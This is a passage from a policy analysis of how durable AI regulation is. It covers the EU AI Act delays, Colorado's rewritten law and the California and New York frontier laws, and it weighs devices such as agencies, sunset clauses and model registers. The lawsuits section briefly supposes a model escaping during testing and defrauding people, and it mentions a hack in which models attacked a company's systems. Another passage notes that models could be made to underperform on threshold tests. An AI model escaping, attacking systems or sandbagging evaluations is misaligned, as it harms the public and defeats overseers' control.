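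### Whether organised beneficiaries protect a rule

The ozone treaty had defenders who would have lost sales if governments had relaxed it. Federal preemption threatened state officials' laws, and EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that 40 attorneys general and hundreds of legislators opposed the ten-year ban. The depositors protected by the bank rules had no comparable organisation, and Congress loosened those rules.

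But the EU's high-risk duties had organised defenders too. The digital rights network EDRi, the consumer organisation BEUC and more than 40 other associations warned against delaying them, according to Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*. They failed to prevent the delay but had more success with the public registration of systems that providers consider low-risk. Civil society groups asked legislators in February 2026 to restore this requirement, the EU's data protection bodies also opposed its removal, and Parliament and the Council brought back a simpler version. In Colorado, labour and consumer groups kept the right to a human appeal but lost the impact assessments.

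Campaigners in both places saved particular provisions but not the main duties. The makers of CFC substitutes and the state officials had more at stake themselves, in sales or authority, which may be why they were more effective. But this explanation is circular if we decide which groups count as organised after seeing which rules held. It also doesn't explain why the general-purpose duties held, since their most visible defender was the Commission.

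### Whether disclosure outlasts duties of care and liability

This explanation fits the American states best. California and New York both dropped a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models but kept a duty to publish a safety framework. Colorado dropped its duty of care but kept its requirement to notify consumers.

Colorado also changed who pays when a system discriminates. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, the old law provided for joint and several liability, which generally allows a victim to recover the full amount from either the developer or its customer. The new law divides liability by fault. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) adds that developers are generally not liable if a customer uses the system outside its intended or documented purpose.

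But legislators cut some disclosure duties too. Colorado no longer requires companies to report discrimination to the attorney general, and California's legislators dropped the duty to report thefts of model weights that hurt nobody. Such reports could prompt an investigation, while a safety framework mostly describes what a company plans to do. Legislators did not cut every duty of this kind, though, and California and New York still require reports of some serious incidents.

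Duties that require more than disclosure have held up better outside the American states. The EU postponed its high-risk duties but kept most of them and added two bans, and the ozone treaty went from a partial limit to a phase-out. Disclosure may hold in the states mainly because it costs developers little, so they have little to gain by removing it.

### Telling a correction from a concession

A correction changes a rule because it has a fault, and a concession changes it because someone with influence wants relief. Many revisions combine the two, and anyone seeking a concession has good reason to call it a correction. Four questions help to separate them:

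- Did new information appear after legislators adopted the rule?
- Did they change only what the fault required?
- Did they replace what they removed with something equivalent?
- Had the people asking for the change already asked before anyone knew of the fault?

The EU's new start dates look largely like a correction. The Commission had requested technical standards in May 2023 and expected them in 2025. In April 2025 the standards bodies said the work would continue into 2026 (Kroet, 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*). *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the European Union, 2025), a presentation to member-state officials, gives a new deadline of August 2026, the month the high-risk duties were due to start. It projected that the first standards would arrive in the second half of that year. The Commission had set this deadline by the end of June 2025, so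 when its spokesperson said on 4 July that there would be no pause, it already knew that companies might not have the standards before the duties began.

The postponement addressed that fault and left most of the duties intact, so little needed replacing, although people have less protection until the duties begin. Legislators also refused some requests, including one from telecoms companies for the duties to start a full year after the standards were ready.

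Other parts of the same law did more than address the late standards, including the permanent exemption for systems launched before the new dates. Late standards also don't explain why the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether AI in a product is high-risk. AI that only assists users or improves performance now falls outside the definition, and whether a system qualifies depends largely on the purpose its provider declares. Legislators justified the narrower definition separately, arguing that the old one was unclear.

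The timing of the companies' requests is harder to interpret. The trade association DigitalEurope asked for a 48-month transition in October 2023, before the EU had adopted the Act (*AI Act trilogues*, 2023). The duties for AI in products will now start 48 months and one day after the Act entered into force. This could suggest that companies used the late standards to get what they already wanted. But one of the reasons DigitalEurope gave was the need for standards to be available in time, so it had also predicted the problem. An early request is stronger evidence of a concession when companies later repeat it for different reasons.

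A real fault may also have been known for years. DigitalEurope's *Joint Statement* (2022) warned that the Act might conflict with machinery law, and anyone could have checked this by comparing the texts. If the requirements that the Commission must now write into machinery law prove equivalent to the Act's, the 2026 change will count as a correction, even though companies had wanted it for years.

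Colorado's removal of the duty of care and the impact assessments looks much more like a concession. The law had never applied, so enforcement could not have revealed a fault. Governor Polis criticised its complexity on the day he signed it, and trade associations objected within a week. Public bodies complained about cost later, but legislators could have responded by funding or exempting them.

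Legislators also went further than clarifying the law's vague terms, and they put nothing equivalent in place of the impact assessments.

A concession isn't necessarily a bad decision. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes the new law as the result of several years of negotiation between groups seeking consumer protection and groups worried about costs. Legislatures often settle disputes this way. The four questions help identify why a rule changed, but not whether the old rule was worth its cost.

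### Industry input as evidence and as pressure

Officials who treated everything industry says as pressure would miss some real faults. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Joint Letter*, for example, asked for a delay because the standards were late, which they were. The best evidence on how much support industry offers for its claims comes from Tran and colleagues' November 2026 study of comments to US federal agencies.

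The researchers found 208 federal notices and kept those that dealt closely with AI and had led to some government response, such as a report or guidance. These had drawn 13,698 comments, and about a fifth remained after the researchers removed very short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns. They then used a language model to extract the citations. When they tested it on comments they had labelled by hand, it found about 90% of the sentences with citations, and about 82% of the sentences it picked out did contain citations.

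Businesses cited less than other organisations, and they mostly cited websites. Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as individual businesses, and government sources about twice as often, so companies' own comments contain only part of the evidence that industry supplies.

More than half of the 779 organisations and people who commented cited their own work at least once. Of these self-citations, 55% came from 38 commenters: 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Preprints (papers that had not yet passed peer review) made up 64% of businesses' citations of their own research, compared with 39% for universities, though the business figure is based on only 117 citations.

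Tran and colleagues interpret the results using the political scientist Roger Pielke's distinction between an "honest broker", who widens the range of options that officials consider, and an "issue advocate", who narrows it. They describe civil society groups as honest brokers and businesses as issue advocates, but their data don't establish this because they did not record which policies each comment supported or how it used its sources. A campaign group can cite many kinds of evidence and still argue for a single policy, while a company may know unpublished facts about its own systems or costs.

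Commenters who cite fewer sources may still have as much influence. Tran and colleagues review earlier research which found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. Tran and colleagues couldn't test this for AI because many of the consultations have not produced a regulation.

A claim's usefulness depends more on whether officials can check it than on who makes it. Officials could confirm that the EU's standards were late by asking the standards bodies. Officials had no comparable way to check the technology industry's warnings that companies would avoid Colorado, because these were predictions. The warnings also often came from people who stood to gain if legislators believed them.

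### Limits of the evidence

Fourteen cases are too few to separate four overlapping explanations, and the cases are not independent. New York copied California's text, a single EU law changed both the high-risk and literacy duties, and AI companies watch each other's policies. Most of the cases also attracted attention because someone disputed the rule, so we can't infer how often AI rules loosen in general from the half that ended with looser rules.

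Rules that nobody proposed are a more serious gap. As in the worked example, a researcher who compared only adopted rules would conclude that light rules last, and would miss the strict ones that legislators had ruled out because they expected pressure. This bias particularly favours the explanation based on disclosure, since disclosure duties may appear to hold well partly because legislators propose the ones they expect developers to tolerate. California is unusual because SB 1047 was public before Wiener wrote its lighter successor. If a sponsor abandons an idea before drafting it, there is no earlier text to compare.

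The table also has gaps because some lobbying was private. For instance, Wiener's office would not say who had asked for particular cuts to SB 53. The table mostly lists people and companies whose positions became public, so it may leave out some who had more influence.

The influence of companies in Colorado is hard to separate from that of the federal government or the governor's own views. Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, notes that a White House order singled out Colorado's law as "burdensome" before the legislature replaced it. According to EPIC, Governor Polis had publicly supported the proposed federal ban on state AI laws, while Colorado's attorney general opposed it.

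The EU was also under pressure from Washington. The US mission in Brussels reportedly lobbied against the code of practice for general-purpose models, and Trump threatened tariffs over EU digital rules, according to Verdict's *EU AI Act delays* (2025). This pressure did not stop the general-purpose duties from starting on time. The Commission was also simplifying EU law in general, so it might have reopened the AI Act even if no developer had asked.

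## Ways to make AI rules last, and what each costs

In the worked example, the rule is revised when the developer's saving times its political weight g exceeds the sum of the revision cost k and the public benefit lost times the rule-maker's weight w. Any measure that helps a rule last has to change one of these terms, and many such measures also make a bad rule harder to correct.

| Device | What it changes | AI example |
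|---|---|---|
| Independent agency | Raises w if the agency is less exposed to lobbying, and k for legislators who want to overrule it | New York's office for frontier developers |
| Higher voting threshold | Raises k | The 60 Senate votes usually needed to override state AI laws |
| Fixed start date | Encourages early spending, which shrinks the saving | EU high-risk duties, from December 2027 |
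| Short gap before a rule applies | Leaves less time for a revision | California's SB 53, in force about three months after signature |
| Automatic tightening or review | Makes opponents pay k to stop a planned change | The Commission's duty to keep the AI Act's criteria for powerful models up to date |
| Sunset clause | Makes supporters pay k to keep a provision | The three-year limit on preemption in a June 2026 draft |
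| Published reasons | Raises the reputational part of k | Changes to safety frameworks under SB 53 |
| Federal floor | Adds each state's k to the total | Trahan's November 2026 bill |
| Private right to sue | Raises k for non-enforcement | Wrongful death suits over chatbots |
| Separating parts of the industry | Lowers g | Callander's proposal, not yet tried |

### Agencies and voting thresholds

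Callander suggests giving AI regulation to an independent agency. Congress could still overrule it, but would usually need 60 votes in the Senate, so a developer seeking relief would have to persuade either the agency or that many senators. American agencies have overlapping responsibilities, so companies and activists can seek out the most sympathetic one unless Congress names the regulator in advance. Congress could name an existing agency, or create a new one to reduce the risk of capture. Callander asks how different finance might look if the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had existed before the abuses of the 2000s.

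A single agency also gives everyone a single place to lobby. Ball expects pressure not only from AI developers but also from doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies, who all have reasons to slow down AI that competes with them. They might ask the agency to require a licensed professional to check AI output. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly. A narrow mandate would address much of this objection, because an agency responsible only for catastrophic risk couldn't grant most of these requests.

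*The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) argues that safety advocates should have focused on building institutions before pressing for binding rules. The AI safety institutes that several governments set up met little resistance and gained expertise that later legislators could use. But an institute that only tests and advises doesn't bind anyone, and Leicht notes that such bodies attract opponents once governments ask them to carry out controversial rules.

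A higher voting threshold raises k directly. In the worked example, raising k from 2 to 7 makes the strict rule hold, but it also makes that rule harder to adopt later. If the light rule is in force, legislators gain 8w − k by tightening it, and the developer will spend up to 11 to stop them. They succeed only if w exceeds 1.625 when k is 2, or 2.25 when k is 7.

Legislators could require a large majority only for loosening a rule. That would keep tightening easy, but it would also make rules that turned out to be too strict harder to loosen. The July version of the FRONTIER Act instead made loosening easier than tightening. An official could raise the law's thresholds, which would exempt developers, but only Congress could lower them.

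### Rules for changing rules

A voting threshold protects a rule only if the threshold itself is hard to change. Until 2000, school bonds in California needed approval from two-thirds of voters, but a simple majority could change that requirement through a ballot proposition. That year, Proposition 39 passed with 53.4% of the vote and lowered the requirement to 55%.

Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose* (final version 2004), start from this case and ask more generally which voting rules would survive a vote on themselves. In their model, a voting rule is the number of votes a proposal needs to pass. Voters don't yet know which future proposals they will support, but each has a known probability of favouring change. Each voter prefers the rule most likely to give them the outcomes they want. A voting rule is self-stable if no alternative can win the number of votes that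 the existing rule requires.

If all voters are equally likely to favour change and their number is odd, only simple majority is self-stable. Each voter expects to be on the larger side more often than not, so they all want the larger side to win. But suppose that four of ten voters favour change 1% of the time and the other six favour it 99% of the time. Simple majority requires six votes, and the six would vote to lower the requirement to four. Only a requirement of seven or eight votes is self-stable in this group. Barbera and Jackson also give an example with five voters in which no rule is self-stable.

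Using a separate rule for amendments helps rules last. A group that decides ordinary business by simple majority is always stable if changing that rule requires unanimity, but not always if it requires two-thirds, which is a common combination. Under the two-thirds requirement, for instance, 11 members of a group of 16 who usually want change can lower the requirement for ordinary decisions.

Barbera and Jackson assume that every vote counts equally. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, lets the group adopt rules that give some members more power than others. In one version of the model, each voter is as likely to support a future proposal as to oppose it, independently of everyone else, and looks only one step ahead. Voters who are indifferent between two voting rules may vote for either, and a rule counts as stable only if it survives whichever way they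 vote. Dictatorship is then the only stable rule among those under which added support never defeats a proposal, unanimous support passes it, and unanimous opposition blocks it.

With three voters, A, B and C, there are eight equally likely combinations of support and opposition. The table shows how many of these combinations give each voter the outcome they want.

| Voting rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
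| Any two of the three can pass a proposal | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Either A or B can pass a proposal alone | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| A decides | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose the group starts with the first rule and someone proposes the second. C would lose from the change, but A and B would get their way as often as before, so they are indifferent and might both vote for it. Two votes are enough to pass it. A can then use the new power to adopt the third rule alone. After that, only A's vote counts, and any other rule would be worse for A, so the dictatorship lasts.

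The result depends heavily on what indifferent voters do. Gafni proves that majority rule among three voters survives if they keep the existing rule when they have nothing to gain, whatever beliefs they share about future proposals. The result also depends on how far ahead voters think. B would refuse the first change after realising that A could then take over, and Gafni calculates that groups of four and five have additional stable rules when voters reason this way.

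Very little of this applies to legislatures. Their members vote in parties, so their preferences are far from independent, and constitutions and courts usually protect each member's equal vote. Gafni had in mind online organisations whose members run them by voting through software, where a vote can change almost anything. The model also concerns who holds power, while most AI disputes are about what a rule requires. But it does show that a change can pass without any pressure if it harms only people who are outvoted or have no vote, a weakness the worked example leaves out.

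### Start dates, reviews and expiry dates

The EU chose fixed start dates for the AI Act's high-risk duties instead of dates that depended on when standards were ready, which gives companies more reason to spend early. Parliament approved the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

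Tying a law's start date to a condition creates problems beyond uncertain timing. Leicht's *A Moving Target* considers laws that take effect only when AI reaches some measurable level. If the condition is vague, such as an expert panel's judgement, companies are left unsure of their obligations. Developers could manipulate a precise condition, such as a test score, by making their models do badly on the test. Legislators also get little credit from voters for a law that does nothing at first.

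A fixed date may arrive before anyone is ready. Legislators could write the law so that a simpler version of the duties starts on that date if the standards are still missing. Companies would then have something concrete to spend money on, and late standards would no longer be a reason to postpone all the duties.

Shortening the gap between a rule's adoption and its application leaves opponents less time to get it changed. In the worked example, the strict rule becomes safe once the developer has spent 8 of its 10 units of up-front money. If it spends evenly over a two-year gap, that takes about 19 months. A revision that takes eight months, as the EU's did, would have to begin within 11 months to finish before then. With a one-year gap, it would have to begin within about seven weeks. This assumes that the developer keeps spending after someone proposes a revision, which may be optimistic.

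Companies can reasonably object that a short gap before a law takes effect leaves small firms unprepared. Governments can partly address this by finishing their guidance before they adopt the law and starting with the duties that cost least to meet. SB 53 could take effect within months because most large developers already had safety policies. A law that required new testing facilities would need a longer gap.

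Automatic tightening changes who has to win a vote. Suppose a law starts with the light rule and switches to the strict one after three years. A developer that wants to avoid the strict rule must then get the law changed, which fails if w is at least 1.125. Without the schedule, legislators would have to vote for the strict rule then, and it would pass only if w exceeded 1.625. If w is between these values, a legislature would keep the strict rule if it were already scheduled but would not pass it in a new vote.

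A schedule can be wrong, however, and companies may hesitate to buy equipment that a later stage will make obsolete. Scheduled reviews let officials respond to new evidence, as the ozone treaty's adjustments did. But developers then know exactly when to press for relief, and officials can loosen a rule more easily once they have reopened it. Limiting reviews to technical thresholds would reduce this danger.

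Sunset clauses shift the advantage to the developer, because the rule ends unless the rule-maker adopts it again. In the worked example, the light rule is safe from repeal. But if it expires, the rule-maker gains only 6 − 2 = 4 by adopting it again, and the developer would spend up to 5 to prevent that, so the rule is not renewed.

Supporters of sunset clauses argue that they make later legislators reconsider decisions that an earlier majority may have made with much less evidence. This is a good argument for putting sunset clauses on provisions that favour developers, who have the money to campaign for renewal. The three-year limit on preemption would have worked this way. So will Colorado's provision letting companies correct a violation before facing penalties, which expires in 2030.

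### Reasons, floors and lawsuits

A duty to publish reasons makes it harder to weaken a rule quietly, and it may also raise w if more voters learn of the change. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their reasons, but lets them do so after the change. Requiring notice before a change takes effect would give critics, employees and officials time to object. The same duty could apply to regulators who grant exemptions or stop enforcing a rule.

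Under a federal floor, developers have to win over each strict state separately. The drawback is that one large state can in effect set policy for people who can't vote there. Congress could respond by overriding a particular state requirement while leaving the floor in place. That would be a narrower decision than banning stricter state laws in advance, and legislators would have to defend it on its merits.

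If people who suffer harm can sue, officials can't end enforcement alone. When only an attorney general can enforce a law, as in Colorado, the duty can lapse if that official doesn't act. People already bring such suits under general law. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) mentions wrongful death suits that blame chatbot companies for young people's suicides.

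Ball doubts that lawsuits are a good way to govern frontier AI. Juries can award very different sums for similar harms. Only about half the money paid in American injury cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal vaccine compensation programme. Lawyers also tend to pursue the richest company involved. If someone caused harm with Manus, a Chinese agent that ran partly on an Anthropic model, Anthropic would probably be the easiest target, regardless of its share of the blame.

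These objections apply mostly to making developers liable for whatever their users do. A right to sue over the breach of a specific duty, such as the duty to report an incident, leaves a jury much less to decide. Ball also accepts that a company could and likely should face liability if its model escapes during testing and defrauds people, since no customer misused the model. The Hugging Face hack was similar, although the models attacked a company's systems rather than defrauding people.

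### Keeping market power out of politics

Callander's second remedy addresses g, the industry's growth. Limiting growth across the whole industry would damage innovation, so Callander proposes shaping it by keeping different sources of political power in different companies. Regulation might separate the companies with the most money from those with many employees and a message that appeals to the public. Whether regulation applies to models or to the applications built on them would also affect which companies oppose each other.

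If separation reduced g from 2 to 1.5 in the worked example, the developer's weighted saving from repeal would fall from 10 to 7.5. That is below the rule-maker's loss of 8, so the light rule would survive. Callander expects another benefit, because competing companies may tell policymakers things about the technology that a united industry would keep to itself.

The largest frontier developers already sell applications built on their own models, so separating the two businesses would mean breaking up existing companies. Those companies would fight the breakup with the same political power the policy is supposed to reduce. Once separated, they could still lobby together when they want the same thing, such as a federal ceiling on state laws. Preventing new combinations, for example by blocking mergers, would be easier, but it would not reduce the power developers already have.

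### The risk of protecting the wrong rule

If a rule targets the wrong thing, making it last may be worse than letting it change. Training-compute thresholds are the clearest example in AI. Lawmakers chose them when developers were improving models mainly by using more data and computing power to train them. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations.

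In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, which could give better answers if it used more computing power to reason after training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models in mathematics and coding, but the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. A few months later, the small o3-mini matched the full o1 in both subjects.

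Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this gap in coverage to shrink as the leading models grow past any threshold set today, though by then the threshold will also cover many ordinary models. The computing power used in training is also hard to measure. A regulator has to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computing power used to generate artificial training data. If a model keeps learning after release, it may not be clear when training ends. Developers can lobby over each of these decisions or design around them.

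A law could target dangerous abilities directly, but then developers would have a reason not to look for them. Another option is to update the threshold. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, notes that the AI Act requires the Commission to keep the Act's criteria current and lets it designate a powerful model that falls below the threshold. These powers make the Act less rigid than it looks from the threshold alone. Caputo still worries that the Act's wording focuses on individual models, while the danger may increasingly come from systems that combine them with other software.

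*Law Proofing the Future* argues from the history of regulating new technology that lawmakers can't gather enough information to write detailed rules for something that changes this fast, and that their early mistakes can lock in existing designs and protect established companies. The article recommends relying mainly on general law about fraud, injury, contracts and crime, which courts can apply to new technology case by case. It says new legislation should be rare, modest and general.

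General law lasts, and a developer would find it hard to win an exemption from fraud law, for example. But courts mostly act after someone has been harmed, which is a serious weakness if the harm could be catastrophic. Ball, who is also sceptical of detailed government rules, objects that relying on general law would leave judges and juries without expertise to set the first standards for frontier AI, in whatever cases happened to reach them.

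### Regulating companies, or letting private bodies regulate them

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest applying frontier rules to companies instead of models. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year or plans to do so in the current one. Company spending changes more slowly than training methods, so legislators would need to update the law less often. The rules would also cover dangers that don't come from any single model, such as poor protection of secret algorithms or an employee sabotaging safety systems.

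A company trigger can miss a small developer that builds a dangerous model cheaply. It can also give the companies it covers a shared reason to oppose it. This happened in finance, which Ball and Ramakrishnan cite as a field where company-based regulation is common. Mid-sized banks eventually persuaded Congress to raise Dodd-Frank's $50 billion company threshold. A high threshold reduces this risk because few firms are close to it, though those few are also the richest.

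Ball's private governance plan goes further in keeping detailed rules out of statutes. A government commission would license several private bodies. Each body would set its own safety standards, which it could update without asking legislators, and would conduct audits at least once a year of the developers that chose it. Certified developers would be protected from injury lawsuits over users' misuse of their models, unless the developers were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

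Developers could shop for the most lenient body. To guard against this, Ball would let the commission withdraw a negligent body's licence, which would remove legal protection from every developer that body had certified. A careful company would therefore avoid a lax body that also certified careless companies. But if several leading developers used the same body, officials might be reluctant to withdraw its licence, because all of them would lose protection at once.

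### Binding later majorities

The democratic objection applies even to a rule with the right target. A law that needs a supermajority to change lets legislators who have left office overrule the ones voters have elected to make decisions now. This is harder to justify for AI than for a settled technology because the later majority will probably know much more about AI.

The objection also applies to deregulation. The proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws would have constrained several future state legislatures. Leicht opposed it partly because governments might need to act urgently on AI at any point.

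Ordinary legislation usually can't bind a later legislature. Even if a statute says that only a two-thirds majority may amend it, a simple majority can normally repeal it, which brings back the problem with California's school bonds. Lasting protection has to come from a constitution, a treaty or another level of government, where mistakes are also hardest to fix.

Easily changed rules don't always give today's majority what it wants. Companies can use money and access to obtain revisions that most voters would reject if they knew about them. Notice periods, published reasons and private lawsuits address this problem without stopping a majority that openly wants a different rule. A supermajority requirement is more objectionable because it blocks that majority too. Fixed dates and automatic schedules fall in between, because changing them requires winning an ordinary vote.

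### Fixing the aims and letting the details change

Legislators can fix a law's aims and procedures while leaving technical details open to revision, which is a middle option between detailed rules that are hard to change and no new rules at all. Such procedures are part of what Hadfield calls "legal infrastructure", the institutions and processes through which governments produce and apply rules.

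One example is a national register of frontier models, which Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed in 2023. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how much computing power and data they used, how they tested a model and what risks they knew of. The model wouldn't have to meet any safety standard to be registered. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered before using it, much as employers check that a new employee may legally work. The government could quickly stop a model's commercial use by suspending its registration.

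The register could begin with a compute threshold and change it later. Hadfield treats such a threshold as a marker of where the government's knowledge ends, so setting it doesn't require predicting where the danger starts. A register could therefore remain useful even if the first threshold was badly chosen. Enforcement would still be difficult for models that anyone can download, and customers might need software that checks a model's status every time they use it.

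Hadfield also supports "regulatory markets", an idea developed with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that inspired Ball's plan. The government would set an outcome. For example, a model must not make it easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. Licensed private regulators would compete to work out the tests and safeguards, and each developer would choose a regulator. The government would check whether each regulator's methods achieved the outcome.

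This answers part of the democratic objection. Hadfield complains that much current AI governance lets companies and industry-led standards bodies decide how much risk is acceptable. In a regulatory market, the government makes that decision and private bodies handle the technical work. The division is less clear in practice, because officials may be unable to measure an outcome such as the risk of a biological attack. A private regulator's choice of tests would then partly determine how much risk the public bears.

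Clark's involvement is a reason for some caution, because Anthropic would be subject to the system. The proposal could still be good for both the public and the company.

### Where the pressure would go

If a rule's aims are hard to change but its details are easy to change, developers will concentrate on the details. Suppose changing the strict rule in the worked example takes an act of Congress, at k = 7, but an office can weaken the rule's technical requirements until they amount to the light rule, at a cost of only 1. The office loses 5 by doing so, counting the public benefit it gives up, but the developer saves 11, so requiring an act of Congress to change the strict rule does not protect it.

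Hadfield notes that the many statistical measures of bias in hiring are incompatible with each other, so a company can satisfy one and fail another. Companies would therefore have good reason to lobby for the measure they already meet. They would also take an interest in who receives a licence to regulate and in how strictly the government reviews those licences.

Adding procedure to every technical decision would slow changes made under pressure from developers, but could make that pressure harder to see. *Law Proofing the Future* describes how American agencies avoided formal rule-making as it became more burdensome and relied more on guidance documents and informal enforcement, which are less transparent. A moderate procedure may therefore protect technical rules better than a very demanding one. Congress could let an office adjust a threshold within set limits, require the office to publish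 the evidence for each change, and keep larger changes for itself.

Developers could also press for smaller budgets. A register needs staff who understand what companies send them, and a government that licenses private regulators has to be able to check their work. Ball points to the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, which was underfunded and used outdated computer systems even though both parties often supported the controls.
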